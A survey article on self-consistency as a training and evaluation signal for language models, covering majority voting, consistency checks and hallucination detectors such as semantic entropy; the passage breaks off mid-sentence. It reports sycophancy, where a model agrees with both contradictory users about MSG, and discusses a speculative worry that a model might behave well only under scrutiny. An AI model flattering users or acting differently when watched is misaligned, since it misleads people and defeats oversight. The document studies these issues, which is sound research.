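# Self-consistency as a training and evaluation signal for language models, and where it fails

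## What a contradiction shows and what agreement does not

A language model is consistent if its answers fit together, whether they answer several related questions or one question asked many times. A model is inconsistent if it gives two different dates for the same battle, or rates a team likelier to win a tournament than to reach the final. Anyone can spot these contradictions without knowing the correct answer. This is useful because the ground truth (the correct answer, established independently of the model) is often expensive to get, and for some questions nobody has it. Researchers therefore use consistency to choose among a model's answers, to find its mistakes and to train it. But a consistent model can still be wrong, and many failures of these methods happen for that reason.

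### How a model answers and how training changes it

Given a prompt $x$, a language model generates an answer $y$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. These probabilities define a distribution over whole answers, $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A sample is one answer drawn at random from this distribution.

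A setting called temperature controls how varied the samples are. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a higher temperature gives less likely tokens a greater chance of being chosen. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, and the same prompt should give the same answer every time. At temperature 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. If the model puts 70% on one answer and 30% on another, repeated samples will show roughly that split.

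Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples. Each example pairs a prompt with a desired answer, and training adjusts $\theta$ to make the desired answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, which doesn't require a desired answer, the model produces samples, a reward function gives each one a numerical score, and training raises the probability of answers that score well. The reward can come from comparison with the ground truth, from human ratings, or from how well the model's own answers agree. Fine-tuning can likewise use pseudo-labels, which are answers that the model produced and that training treats as correct.

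### Relations between questions and between answers

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) state the idea in general form in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If some inputs stand in a relation $P$, then the correct answers to them must stand in a relation $Q$, whatever those answers are. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must, to be consistent, give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because no team can win without surviving it.

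The simplest case is repeated sampling, where the inputs are identical and the answers should mean the same. *Ask Again* (2026) compared repeated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity and found that at most 0.062% of pairs matched word for word. Researchers therefore have to compare meanings, for instance by treating two answers as the same if each implies the other. Two answers can also differ in meaning without contradicting each other. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, give the example of a request to name a noble gas, for which "helium" and "krypton" are both correct.

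A paraphrase changes a question's wording but not its correct answer. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions from four sets of factual and mathematical problems. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but individual answers flipped between right and wrong, with mismatch rates that reached more than 23%. The gains and losses must therefore have largely cancelled out in the average. The models often answered at least one version of a question correctly, which suggests that they had the knowledge and that the wording determined whether they produced the right answer.

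Negating a prompt should change the answer, since no city can correctly complete both "a city in France is" and "a city that is not in France is". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) negated prompts that models had completed correctly, and the models changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 logically equivalent versions of the same problems. The model was consistent on all of the problems that used De Morgan's laws (by which "not both" means the same as "at least one not"), but on only half of those with nested negations.

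An irrelevant cue, such as the user's opinion, should not change a model's answer. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about the flavouring MSG, in which one user suggests that it is safe, another suggests that it is harmful, and the model agrees with both. Agreeing with a user's stated view even when it is wrong is called sycophancy.

A model can also contradict its own answer when asked to judge it. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 to 7+8, then said "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, looked for such contradictions in tasks from arithmetic to rewriting text, and found GPT-4 consistent about 76% of the time. If they had only asked the model whether its answer was correct, a model that always said "correct" would have scored perfectly. So for some tasks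 they asked for a wrong answer half the time, at random, and for others they had the model pick its own answer out of two options in random order. A model that always says yes, or always picks the first option, is then consistent only about half the time, as it would be by guessing.

### Why agreement proves less

A rule is sound if the correct answers obey it. If a model's answers break a sound rule, at least one of them is wrong, but the contradiction alone does not show which. Agreement does not prove that the answers are correct, because wrong answers can also obey the rule.

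In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three models the same table of gene statistics and asked each of them ten times for the top 20 genes in a borderline range. Each model returned the same set of genes on every run. Riasat then compared each set with the one from a standard statistical procedure, dividing the number of genes in both sets by the number in at least one. GPT-5.2 scored 0.14, Gemini 3 scored 1.00 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.00. We can't tell from one dataset how common the problem is, but these results show that a model can give the same answer every time whether that answer matches the standard procedure's completely, slightly or not at all.

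Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer across samples, which they call a self-consistent error. They counted an error as self-consistent if the answer at temperature 0 and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. Checking for disagreement between samples therefore misses a larger share of a larger model's errors.

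Recent models also repeat themselves more reliably, at least in simple settings. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure amount of play money and an even chance of winning 20 units, and estimated the sure amount at which each model was indifferent between the two. Over repeated runs, this amount had a standard deviation of at most 0.034 units for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, against 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. Questions about risk preference have no correct answer, so the experiment did not measure accuracy. But if a model nearly always repeats its answers, right or wrong, then repetition on a particular question is very little evidence that the answer is right.

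A contradiction shows an error only if the consistency rule is sound. Riasat also compared two prompts intended as rewordings of each other, and Gemini's two sets of genes barely overlapped (0.08). But one prompt stressed statistical significance and the other effect size, and Riasat grants that the models may have been responding to a real difference in the request. If so, both sets could have been right. Fluri and colleagues checked their automatically generated paraphrases by hand for this reason, but warn that some unsound ones may remain.

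### Choosing, flagging and training

The effect of this asymmetry depends on how researchers use the signal. Some use it to choose an answer. The simplest method is majority voting, often called "self-consistency" in the literature, in which they draw several samples and take the most frequent answer. This works as long as the correct answer is also the model's most common one. Others use disagreement to flag a likely error. If the rule they check is sound, a violation reliably indicates an error, but they may wrongly treat the absence of violations as proof that the answers are correct.

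In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2025) adapted an existing method for selecting answers from finished models into a way to train them. A wrong answer that wins the vote in a finished model affects only that one result, but during training the update also makes the answer more probable, so the next round of samples will agree on it more strongly.

Agreement can still be a useful training signal. It doesn't prove that an answer is correct, but it can be good evidence if correct answers coincide more often than wrong ones do. Li and colleagues kept only cases where a model's answer was consistent with its later judgement, and fine-tuned the model on these pseudo-labels, using no labelled data. Consistency in Alpaca-30B, an open model, rose from 60% to 93%. The quality of its answers improved by 16% and the accuracy of its judgements by 6.3%. In these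 tasks, the filtered data evidently contained enough correct material to help.

### The case for optimising consistency

Pres and colleagues make the strongest general case for the approach in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that standard fine-tuning and reinforcement learning score one prompt and one answer at a time, whereas many faults can be found only by comparing answers. Each reply about MSG could earn a high reward from a rater who sees only that reply, because the sycophancy is visible only when the two are compared.

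They concede that consistency might emerge from enough ordinary training, but argue that developers are close to running out of easily obtained text while the faults persist. The evidence from 2026, as far as it bears on this, seems mixed. Mikaelson and colleagues found that OpenAI's models became more consistent from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, with a few exceptions among the smaller ones, but GPT-5.4 still failed on half of the nested negations.

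Pres and colleagues also argue that a relation between replies is often easier to specify than a right answer. For example, judging whether two replies about MSG agree takes no knowledge of toxicology. They suggest that language models could do much of this judging and also write the related prompts.

Their general objective is to make the following quantity large:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_1),\,\ldots,\,y_n \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_n)}\left[\phi(x_1,\ldots,x_n,\,y_1,\ldots,y_n)\right]$$

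In words: take a group of related prompts, draw one answer to each, score the whole group with a consistency function $\phi$, and average over many draws. For a rule of the form "if the prompts stand in relation $R$, the answers must stand in relation $S$", the function is

$$\phi = \mathbb{1}[R \rightarrow S] - 1$$

The first term is 1 if the answers obey the rule and 0 if they break it, so $\phi$ is 0 for a consistent group and −1 for an inconsistent one. The average of $\phi$ is minus the probability of a contradiction.

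Suppose a model answers "safe" 90% of the time to a user who thinks MSG is safe, and 20% of the time to a user who thinks it harmful. Two samples, one for each user, then agree with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, and the average score is −0.74. A model that always answers "safe" gets the maximum score of 0, and so does one that always answers "harmful", because the score doesn't depend on whether MSG is safe. The score also rewards certainty. A model that answers "safe" half the time to both users treats them alike, but it scores −0.5 because two independent samples disagree half the time. If it instead favours one answer equally for both users, it can raise its score by giving that answer more often.

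Pres and colleagues therefore want to combine consistency with an ordinary objective $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$, such as fine-tuning on correct answers or a penalty for drifting away from the original model. One version maximises $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ plus $\lambda$ times the average of $\phi$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight given to consistency. Another requires the average of $\phi$ to be exactly 0. A third trains the model towards the nearest distribution that obeys the rule. In practice this usually means sampling answers, discarding the inconsistent ones and fine-tuning on the rest, much as Li and colleagues did.

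The paper also relies on the ordinary objective to prevent degenerate solutions. Consistency alone would reward a model for becoming so cautious that it never commits itself, because such a model never contradicts itself. Whether the added term is strong enough to prevent this depends on the case, and the paper reports no experiments that settle the question.

They also anticipate the objection that their proposal only replaces the problem of specifying right answers with that of specifying the right $\phi$. They reply that specifying $\phi$ is easier. This is plausible for sums and yes-or-no questions, but less so for open ones. Rodriguez and colleagues show, for example, why one natural requirement fails, namely that a model find an answer probable to the extent that it judges the answer correct. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, but any sensible speaker asked to name one will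 say helium far more often. Their correction, which they needed a theoretical model of a rational speaker to derive, subtracts the log-probability of the same answer when the prompt asks for a wrong one.

Concerns about rigidity and loss of capability are harder to answer, because context sometimes ought to change a response. Pres and colleagues call it an open empirical question when consistency makes a model robust and when it makes it harmfully rigid, and they would accept some loss of accuracy for a model that could reliably explain its own behaviour. Mikaelson and colleagues found something close to this rigidity in GPT-5.6 Sol, which tended to treat risky choices as pure arithmetic, whatever the payoff consisted of and even where legal constraints applied. They were not studying consistency training, so their finding is not evidence that such training causes the problem, but it does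 show that a model can score well on consistency by ignoring things that matter.

The paper's appendix raises a more speculative worry that strong pressure to behave consistently everywhere might lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, including the fact that people train and test it. A model with bad aims could use this to behave well only under scrutiny. Pres and colleagues don't think the objection is decisive, because they expect models that describe themselves reliably to be easier to oversee. I put less weight on that reply than they do, because a consistency score can only measure how well a model's self-description matches the behaviour that someone has thought to test.

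## Majority voting over sampled answers

In early 2022, the standard way to get a language model to solve a reasoning problem was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt shows a few worked examples and the model writes out its steps before answering. Researchers usually used greedy decoding (temperature 0), so each question got one chain of reasoning and one answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) kept the prompt but sampled many chains for each question.

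They began with a prompt containing hand-written worked examples (eight for the arithmetic tasks) and the question. They then sampled 40 responses at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7, so that the reasoning varied. A simple program extracted the final answer from each response, usually whatever followed the words "The answer is", and ignored the reasoning. The most frequent answer won:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

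Here $a_i$ is the answer from sample $i$, and $m$ is the number of samples. The winning answer needs more votes than any other but does not need more than half, so "majority voting" is strictly plurality voting.

The method rests on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that correct chains of reasoning tend to end at the same answer even when they differ, while faulty chains go wrong in different ways and end at different answers. The results fitted this hypothesis. The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several steps of common-sense inference).

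| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote of 40 | StrategyQA, greedy | StrategyQA, vote of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2-20B | 4.1 | 7.3 | 53.3 | 54.9 |
| LaMDA-137B | 17.1 | 27.7 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 56.5 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 | 78.0 | 73.4 | 79.8 |

These were large gains for a method that needed no training and no labelled answers beyond the examples in the prompt. Voting can only pick answers that the model already produces. The weakest model gained least on GSM8K, and it scored zero with and without the vote on a puzzle about joining the last letters of words.

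Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each chain's vote by the probability the model assigned to it. With probabilities adjusted for length, PaLM-540B scored 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for an unweighted vote. The model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong chains, so weighting made little difference.

Majority voting works only if answers can match exactly, which summaries and essays almost never do. In *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) therefore put eight responses into one prompt and asked the model to pick the one most consistent with the rest. On GSM8K, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% this way and 90.4% with an ordinary majority vote. On TruthfulQA, a set of open questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 62.1% to 67.7%. The model counts imperfectly,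 though, and GSM8K accuracy fell when the researchers raised the number of responses from 8 to 16. For summaries, asking for the most detailed response gave better scores than asking for the most consistent one.

### When the most common answer is right

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. A vote of five is right if at least three samples are:

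$$P(\text{vote right}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} p^k (1-p)^{5-k}$$

For $p = 0.6$ the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the vote is right about 68% of the time. For $p = 0.4$ it is right about 32% of the time. With 25 votes, these figures are roughly 85% and 15%. More samples therefore help when $p = 0.6$ and hurt when $p = 0.4$, but the person running the vote sees growing agreement in both cases.

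With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and three different wrong answers 20% of the time each, a large enough vote will almost always be right. If the model is still right 40% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, a large vote will almost always pick that wrong answer, because the errors are concentrated instead of spread out.

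Bay and Yearick (2026) state formally, in *When More Sampling Hurts*, that the vote converges to the model's most probable answer as the number of samples grows. Benchmark accuracy therefore converges to the share of questions on which that answer is correct, and extra sampling eventually stops raising it. They measured this on published samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, with 256 attempts at each of 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500). A single attempt was right about 27% of the time, and voting raised accuracy to 45% after about 64 samples. Yet at least one of the 256 attempts was correct on 88% of the problems, so on about 43% of the problems the model produced the right answer but voting selected a wrong one.

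In the same data, the model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. More than half of the vote's successes therefore came from problems where most samples were wrong, but the errors were scattered enough that the correct answer was still the most common.

The comparison with a jury can mislead. In Condorcet's classical theorem, a large jury is almost certainly right if its members judge independently and each is right more often than not. Samples from a language model are usually independent in that the software draws each one without regard to the others, and Bay and Yearick found that a problem's success rate hardly changed across five separate sessions. But all the samples come from the same distribution, so if a problem makes a particular mistake likely, or the training data contain a popular misconception, every sample has the same raised chance of repeating it.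 Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of what the model tends to answer, whether or not that answer is right.

Cai, Kulik and Choudhury (2026), in *ARBITER*, describe the reasoning chains for a given question as falling into a few clusters, each leading to one answer. In their account, the vote picks the most stable cluster even when a smaller one is correct.

### Gains on average, losses on most questions

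Majority voting can raise average accuracy on a benchmark while lowering the chance of a correct answer on most of its questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled 64 answers to each of the 198 graduate-level, four-option science questions in GPQA Diamond. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, it raised the average from 27.3% to 31.3% but lowered the chance of a correct answer on 65.7%.

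These figures are compatible because the losses are mostly smaller than the gains. For example, a large vote cuts the chance of success from 25% to nearly zero when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, but raises it from 40% to nearly 100% when the right answer leads. Bahuguna counts any fall as harm, so the 56.6% figure reflects how often the leading answer was wrong more than how much the vote reduced accuracy. Llama-3-8B also scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing, which makes Qwen the better evidence.

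*Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) traces a related effect to the mix of questions in a benchmark. It explains that more votes improve results on easy questions and worsen them on hard ones, so overall performance can rise and then fall as the number of samples grows.

### Long inputs

A model is especially likely to repeat the same error across samples when it has to find something in a long document, because models tend to favour certain parts of the input regardless of content. Byerly and Khashabi (2026), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, tested eight models, from 3-billion-parameter open ones to GPT-4o, on seven data sets of summaries and questions about long texts. They took eight samples at temperature 1 and compared the answer selected from them with a single greedy one. The selected answers were better by a statistically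 significant amount for only 3 of the 56 combinations of model and data set.

For the open-ended tasks, GPT-4o picked the best of the eight responses. Only QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, used a majority vote, and no model gained significantly on it. Llama-3.1-8B lost the most, an estimated 4.3 to 7.8 points (95% interval), while GPT-4o lost 0.3 to 1.7. Some of the loss may come from comparing samples at temperature 1 with a greedy answer, since the samples are noisier, particularly from small models.

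A further experiment gives better evidence that position was the cause. Byerly and Khashabi gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document between the beginning, middle and end. The models became steadily less accurate at identifying the document as it moved later. With 30 documents and the correct one at the end, in nearly 60% of cases none of the eight samples identified it, so no method of choosing among them could have succeeded. Selecting from eight samples lowered retrieval accuracy by 20–25% for Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Using 16 samples lowered it further, and changing the temperature or prompt layout did not remove the effect of position.

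### Stronger models leave less to correct

Majority voting can improve accuracy only slightly when a model already answers nearly every question correctly. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) tested two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models, using a second model to combine the samples instead of counting votes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, when Loo drew 20 samples instead of one, and token use grew about 20-fold. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500 with 15 samples, and token use grew about 15-fold.

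Loo concludes that the method has become wasteful and that extra samples can add noise. Extra samples do use more compute, but the evidence that they add noise is thin. Flash-Lite answered only 250 questions, so a difference of 0.4 points is a single question, and the slight fall in accuracy that Loo saw at the highest sample counts on MATH-500 could easily be chance. A small gain also doesn't necessarily mean that voting has stopped working. Voting corrected four fifths of the 2% of answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro had wrong, although that amounts to eight questions at most.

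Results on a larger set of questions, from the American law school admission test, support the same reading. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), researchers sampled five answers from GPT-5 on each of 1,037 questions, and majority voting raised accuracy from 97.3% to 99.0%. They call the improvement negligible and say the remaining errors of leading models are typically the same in all five samples. But GPT-5's first answer was wrong on about 28 questions, and voting corrected 18 of those without spoiling any correct answer. Two small models improved more, by 3.9 and 4.9 points, but voting also switched far more of their answers between right and wrong. For one of them, it corrected 98 answers and spoiled 58.

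A more careful test of whether reasoning models suit voting comes from Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of reasoning using the same parameters, so Althoubi could switch reasoning on and off and leave everything else unchanged. For each problem, the experiment drew eight samples and measured how likely two wrong ones were to coincide:

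$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a (n_a - 1)}{n (n - 1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of wrong samples and $n_a$ the number that give the particular wrong answer $a$. With reasoning on, $C$ rose in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). On MATH-500 it went from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Reasoning therefore made errors more alike, which should make voting less useful.

It also made errors rarer, reducing the average share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right from 36.9% to 13.6%. On MATH-500 the two effects roughly cancelled. Reasoning models gained 1.1 points from voting and the others gained 3.5, but the reasoning models had about a third as much room for improvement, and both groups gained a quarter of the points available to them. A shrinking gain in points is therefore a poor measure of whether voting works.

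### Agreement as a measure of confidence

The winning answer's share of the votes can overstate the probability that it is correct. Using that share as a confidence estimate fails completely on the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues counted, and detection methods such as semantic entropy build on a similar idea. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) examined how often high agreement goes with a wrong answer. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a mathematics contest with whole-number answers.

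GPT-4.1, the largest model in that family and the most consistent one on GPQA, reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of GPQA questions, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement on 62% of the questions, and its agreed answer was wrong in 36% of those.

Each entry in these figures is one participant's run on one question. The GPT-4.1 comparison covered 182 GPQA questions, each run by about 2.5 participants on average, for roughly 450 entries. Questions that more people ran therefore count for more. A run is "confidently wrong" if it has at least 80% agreement but no more than 30% of the samples are correct. Ding also reports by question that GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every run on 28% of the questions and in at least one run on 50%.

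High agreement did make errors slightly less likely. GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong in 52% of all its GPQA entries and in 48% of those with at least 80% agreement. These figures imply an error rate of about 65% where agreement was lower, so low agreement should change the estimated chance of error more than high agreement does. But an 80% share of the votes does not mean an 80% chance of being right.

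GPT-4.1 is a frontier model only by 2025 standards, and it has no reasoning training. The participants also wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed versions and one prompt. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than the smaller model did, but the two were equally accurate. A small check with ten samples per question suggests that newer models still have this problem. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 GPQA questions and was wrong on 36% of those, while the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions. Some GPQA questions may have ambiguous or incorrect answer keys, which would inflate these error rates.

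Models make fewer errors on easier material, but those errors are no easier to detect. Bahuguna cites an experiment in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 90% of financial questions correctly. The models were highly consistent across rewordings on 60% of the questions they got wrong.

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's GPT-4.1 data by simulation. For each question, they used the other participants' runs to estimate how often the model favoured each wrong option, then drew independent samples at those rates. The simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement behind wrong majorities on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. A stable preference for one wrong option therefore accounts for most of the agreement on GPQA, though the analysis does not show where that preference comes from.

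Sampled answers to a multiple-choice question may agree partly because of the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer was the same option in every order on only 56% of the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's on 35%. An ordinary vote draws every sample with the options in the same order, so it counts a preference for a position as agreement about the science.

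### Where voting still pays

Voting remains useful for hard problems with short answers, provided that the model often finds the right answer and its wrong answers vary. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 512 answers per problem from GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Voting raised accuracy from 78.9% to 92.9% on problems from the 2025 HMMT, a student mathematics tournament, and from 91.8% to 97.0% on the 2025 AIME. Such gains can require a lot of computation. Raising the much smaller Qwen3-8B from 68% to 82% on the same AIME took 511 extra reasoning chains per question and 100 million extra tokens.

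Better models can need fewer votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives examples from a series of AI mathematics competitions. The winning entry in 2024 used 48 votes per problem and solved 29 out of 50, and the 2025 winner used 64 and solved 34. An entry in 2026 used a stronger off-the-shelf model with eight votes and solved 42. Each year had different problems, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

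Attempts to improve on plain majority voting have had mixed results. Fu and colleagues kept only the 10% of chains whose endings the model had generated most confidently, and weighted their votes by confidence. Compared with plain voting, this raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy to 99.9% on AIME but lowered it to 88.9% on HMMT. Althoubi compared seven weighting methods with plain voting on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

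Where a reliable check exists, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker, using it is better than voting. In Bay and Yearick's data, a perfect check would have raised the small Llama model's score from 45% to 88%. Voting is for questions that have no such check, which is also why researchers have used it to supply rewards in training.

Agreement is more dependable as a guide to how much computation to spend. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) introduced a rule that draws samples one at a time and stops when the leading answer is very unlikely to lose its lead. In a simulation on his course data, Ding found that stopping at consensus cut the average number of samples from 50 to 19.8 without changing the vote's error rate. The rule only has to predict which answer the full vote would choose, so it works even though agreement is a weak sign of truth. If 15 of the first 16 samples agree,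 the next 34 will rarely change the result, whether or not it is correct.

Bahuguna's experiment drew eight samples per question, accepted the leading answer if it had at least 75% of the votes, and otherwise extended the vote to 64 samples. With this rule, Qwen2.5-7B used 40 samples on average and scored 36.8%, almost exactly its score with 64 votes on every question. The rule saved over a third of the computation but could not identify the questions on which voting did harm.

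Using agreement to decide which model should answer is riskier. Ding simulated a system that sent low-agreement GPQA questions from cheaper models to GPT-4.1. Its accuracy was at most 36%, compared with 40% for GPT-4.1-mini alone, because the system passed the hard questions to a model that was more consistent but no more accurate.

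## Detecting false answers by how much repeated answers differ

Repeated samples can also serve as a warning, because a model that makes up a fact often makes up a different one the next time. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used this to find hallucinations (fluent but false statements) in long passages. They took the passage they wanted to check, drew 20 more from the same prompt at temperature 1, and tested whether each new passage supported each sentence of the original. The best of their five versions put this question to a language model and scored "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. A sentence's score is the average over the $N$ new passages:

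$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

$x_i^n$ is the score of sentence $i$ against passage $n$. If 15 of the 20 passages fail to support a sentence, it scores 0.75. The method needs neither reference text nor access to the model's probabilities.

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. About 73% contained something false. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which random flagging would score 73.0 and perfect flagging would score 100. Their method scored 93.4, while GPT-3's own token probabilities scored at most 87.5. Replacing its 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the score only to 93.6. The real article helped much more on the harder task of finding wholly false sentences in passages that GPT-3 had not made up entirely,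 where it raised the score from 53.2 to 65.3.

### Semantic entropy

For short answers, researchers can measure disagreement more exactly with semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it in a *Nature* paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread. It is 0 if one outcome has all the probability, and it rises as more outcomes share it. The method groups answers by meaning before computing entropy, because otherwise "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as different answers and make the entropy misleadingly high.

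Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question at temperature 1. They put two answers in the same group if each entailed the other in the context of the question, and used GPT-3.5 to judge this. An answer that matched no existing group started a new one. They then computed

$$SE = -\sum_i P(C_i) \ln P(C_i)$$

where $P(C_i)$ is the probability of group $i$. If the model's token probabilities are available, $P(C_i)$ comes from adding up the probabilities of the answers in the group and rescaling so that all groups sum to 1. Otherwise it is simply the group's share of the samples, which worked about as well.

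Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2. By the simpler version, the entropy is

$$-(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Two groups of five would give 0.69, although the leading answer's share of the vote is 50% in both cases. Ten answers that all differ in meaning give the maximum, 2.30. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, whether they are all right or all wrong.

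The method is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (KRAS G12D) in response to the same prompt.

They tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and arithmetic word problems. They left out any source passages that came with the questions, because the models made too few errors to study when given the passages. For each question they also generated one answer at low temperature, and checked whether the entropy of the ten samples could predict if that answer was wrong.

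Each detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy scored 0.790 and entropy over exact wordings scored 0.691. P(True), which prompts the model to judge whether its main answer is true given its sampled answers, scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's internal states scored 0.687.

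Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ by covering different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims and generated questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether a claim was likely to be true.

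Entropy can also be high when the answers are correct. Asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date, and the grouping step treated these as different answers. Some questions also have several right answers. For example, the number of jurors in a criminal trial depends on the country.

Farquhar and colleagues say the method is not meant to catch consistent errors learned from common misconceptions in the training data, falsehoods a model produces in pursuit of a reward, or systematic failures of reasoning. Their test counted all of these as errors, so they regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must have been a main type of error, because the classifier could in principle detect other types and still did worse. That inference is reasonable for these models,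 which were answering from memory, but it depends on how many of a model's errors vary between samples.

### Errors that do not vary

Tan and colleagues found that that proportion falls as models grow. They also tested how well existing detectors catch self-consistent errors and errors that vary, using answers from four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model they built two test sets, one where all the wrong answers were self-consistent and one where they all varied, with the same numbers of right and wrong answers in both. The table gives each detector's AUROC, averaged over the four models and two sets of questions (science and trivia).

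| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Classifier on the model's internal states | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Semantic entropy does worse than guessing at detecting self-consistent errors. Those errors have almost no entropy, while some correct answers vary, so the method tends to rate correct answers as more likely to be wrong than the errors. This failure follows largely from the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected these errors for their lack of variation. The drop in the other detectors' performance is more informative, because the definition doesn't require repeated errors to score as confident on those measures.

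The classifiers are probes, small neural networks trained on labelled right and wrong answers to predict correctness from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). For the table, Tan and colleagues trained them on one set of questions and tested them on the other. To bring in a second model, they gave it the question and the first model's answer, and trained another probe on its activations. The combined score is

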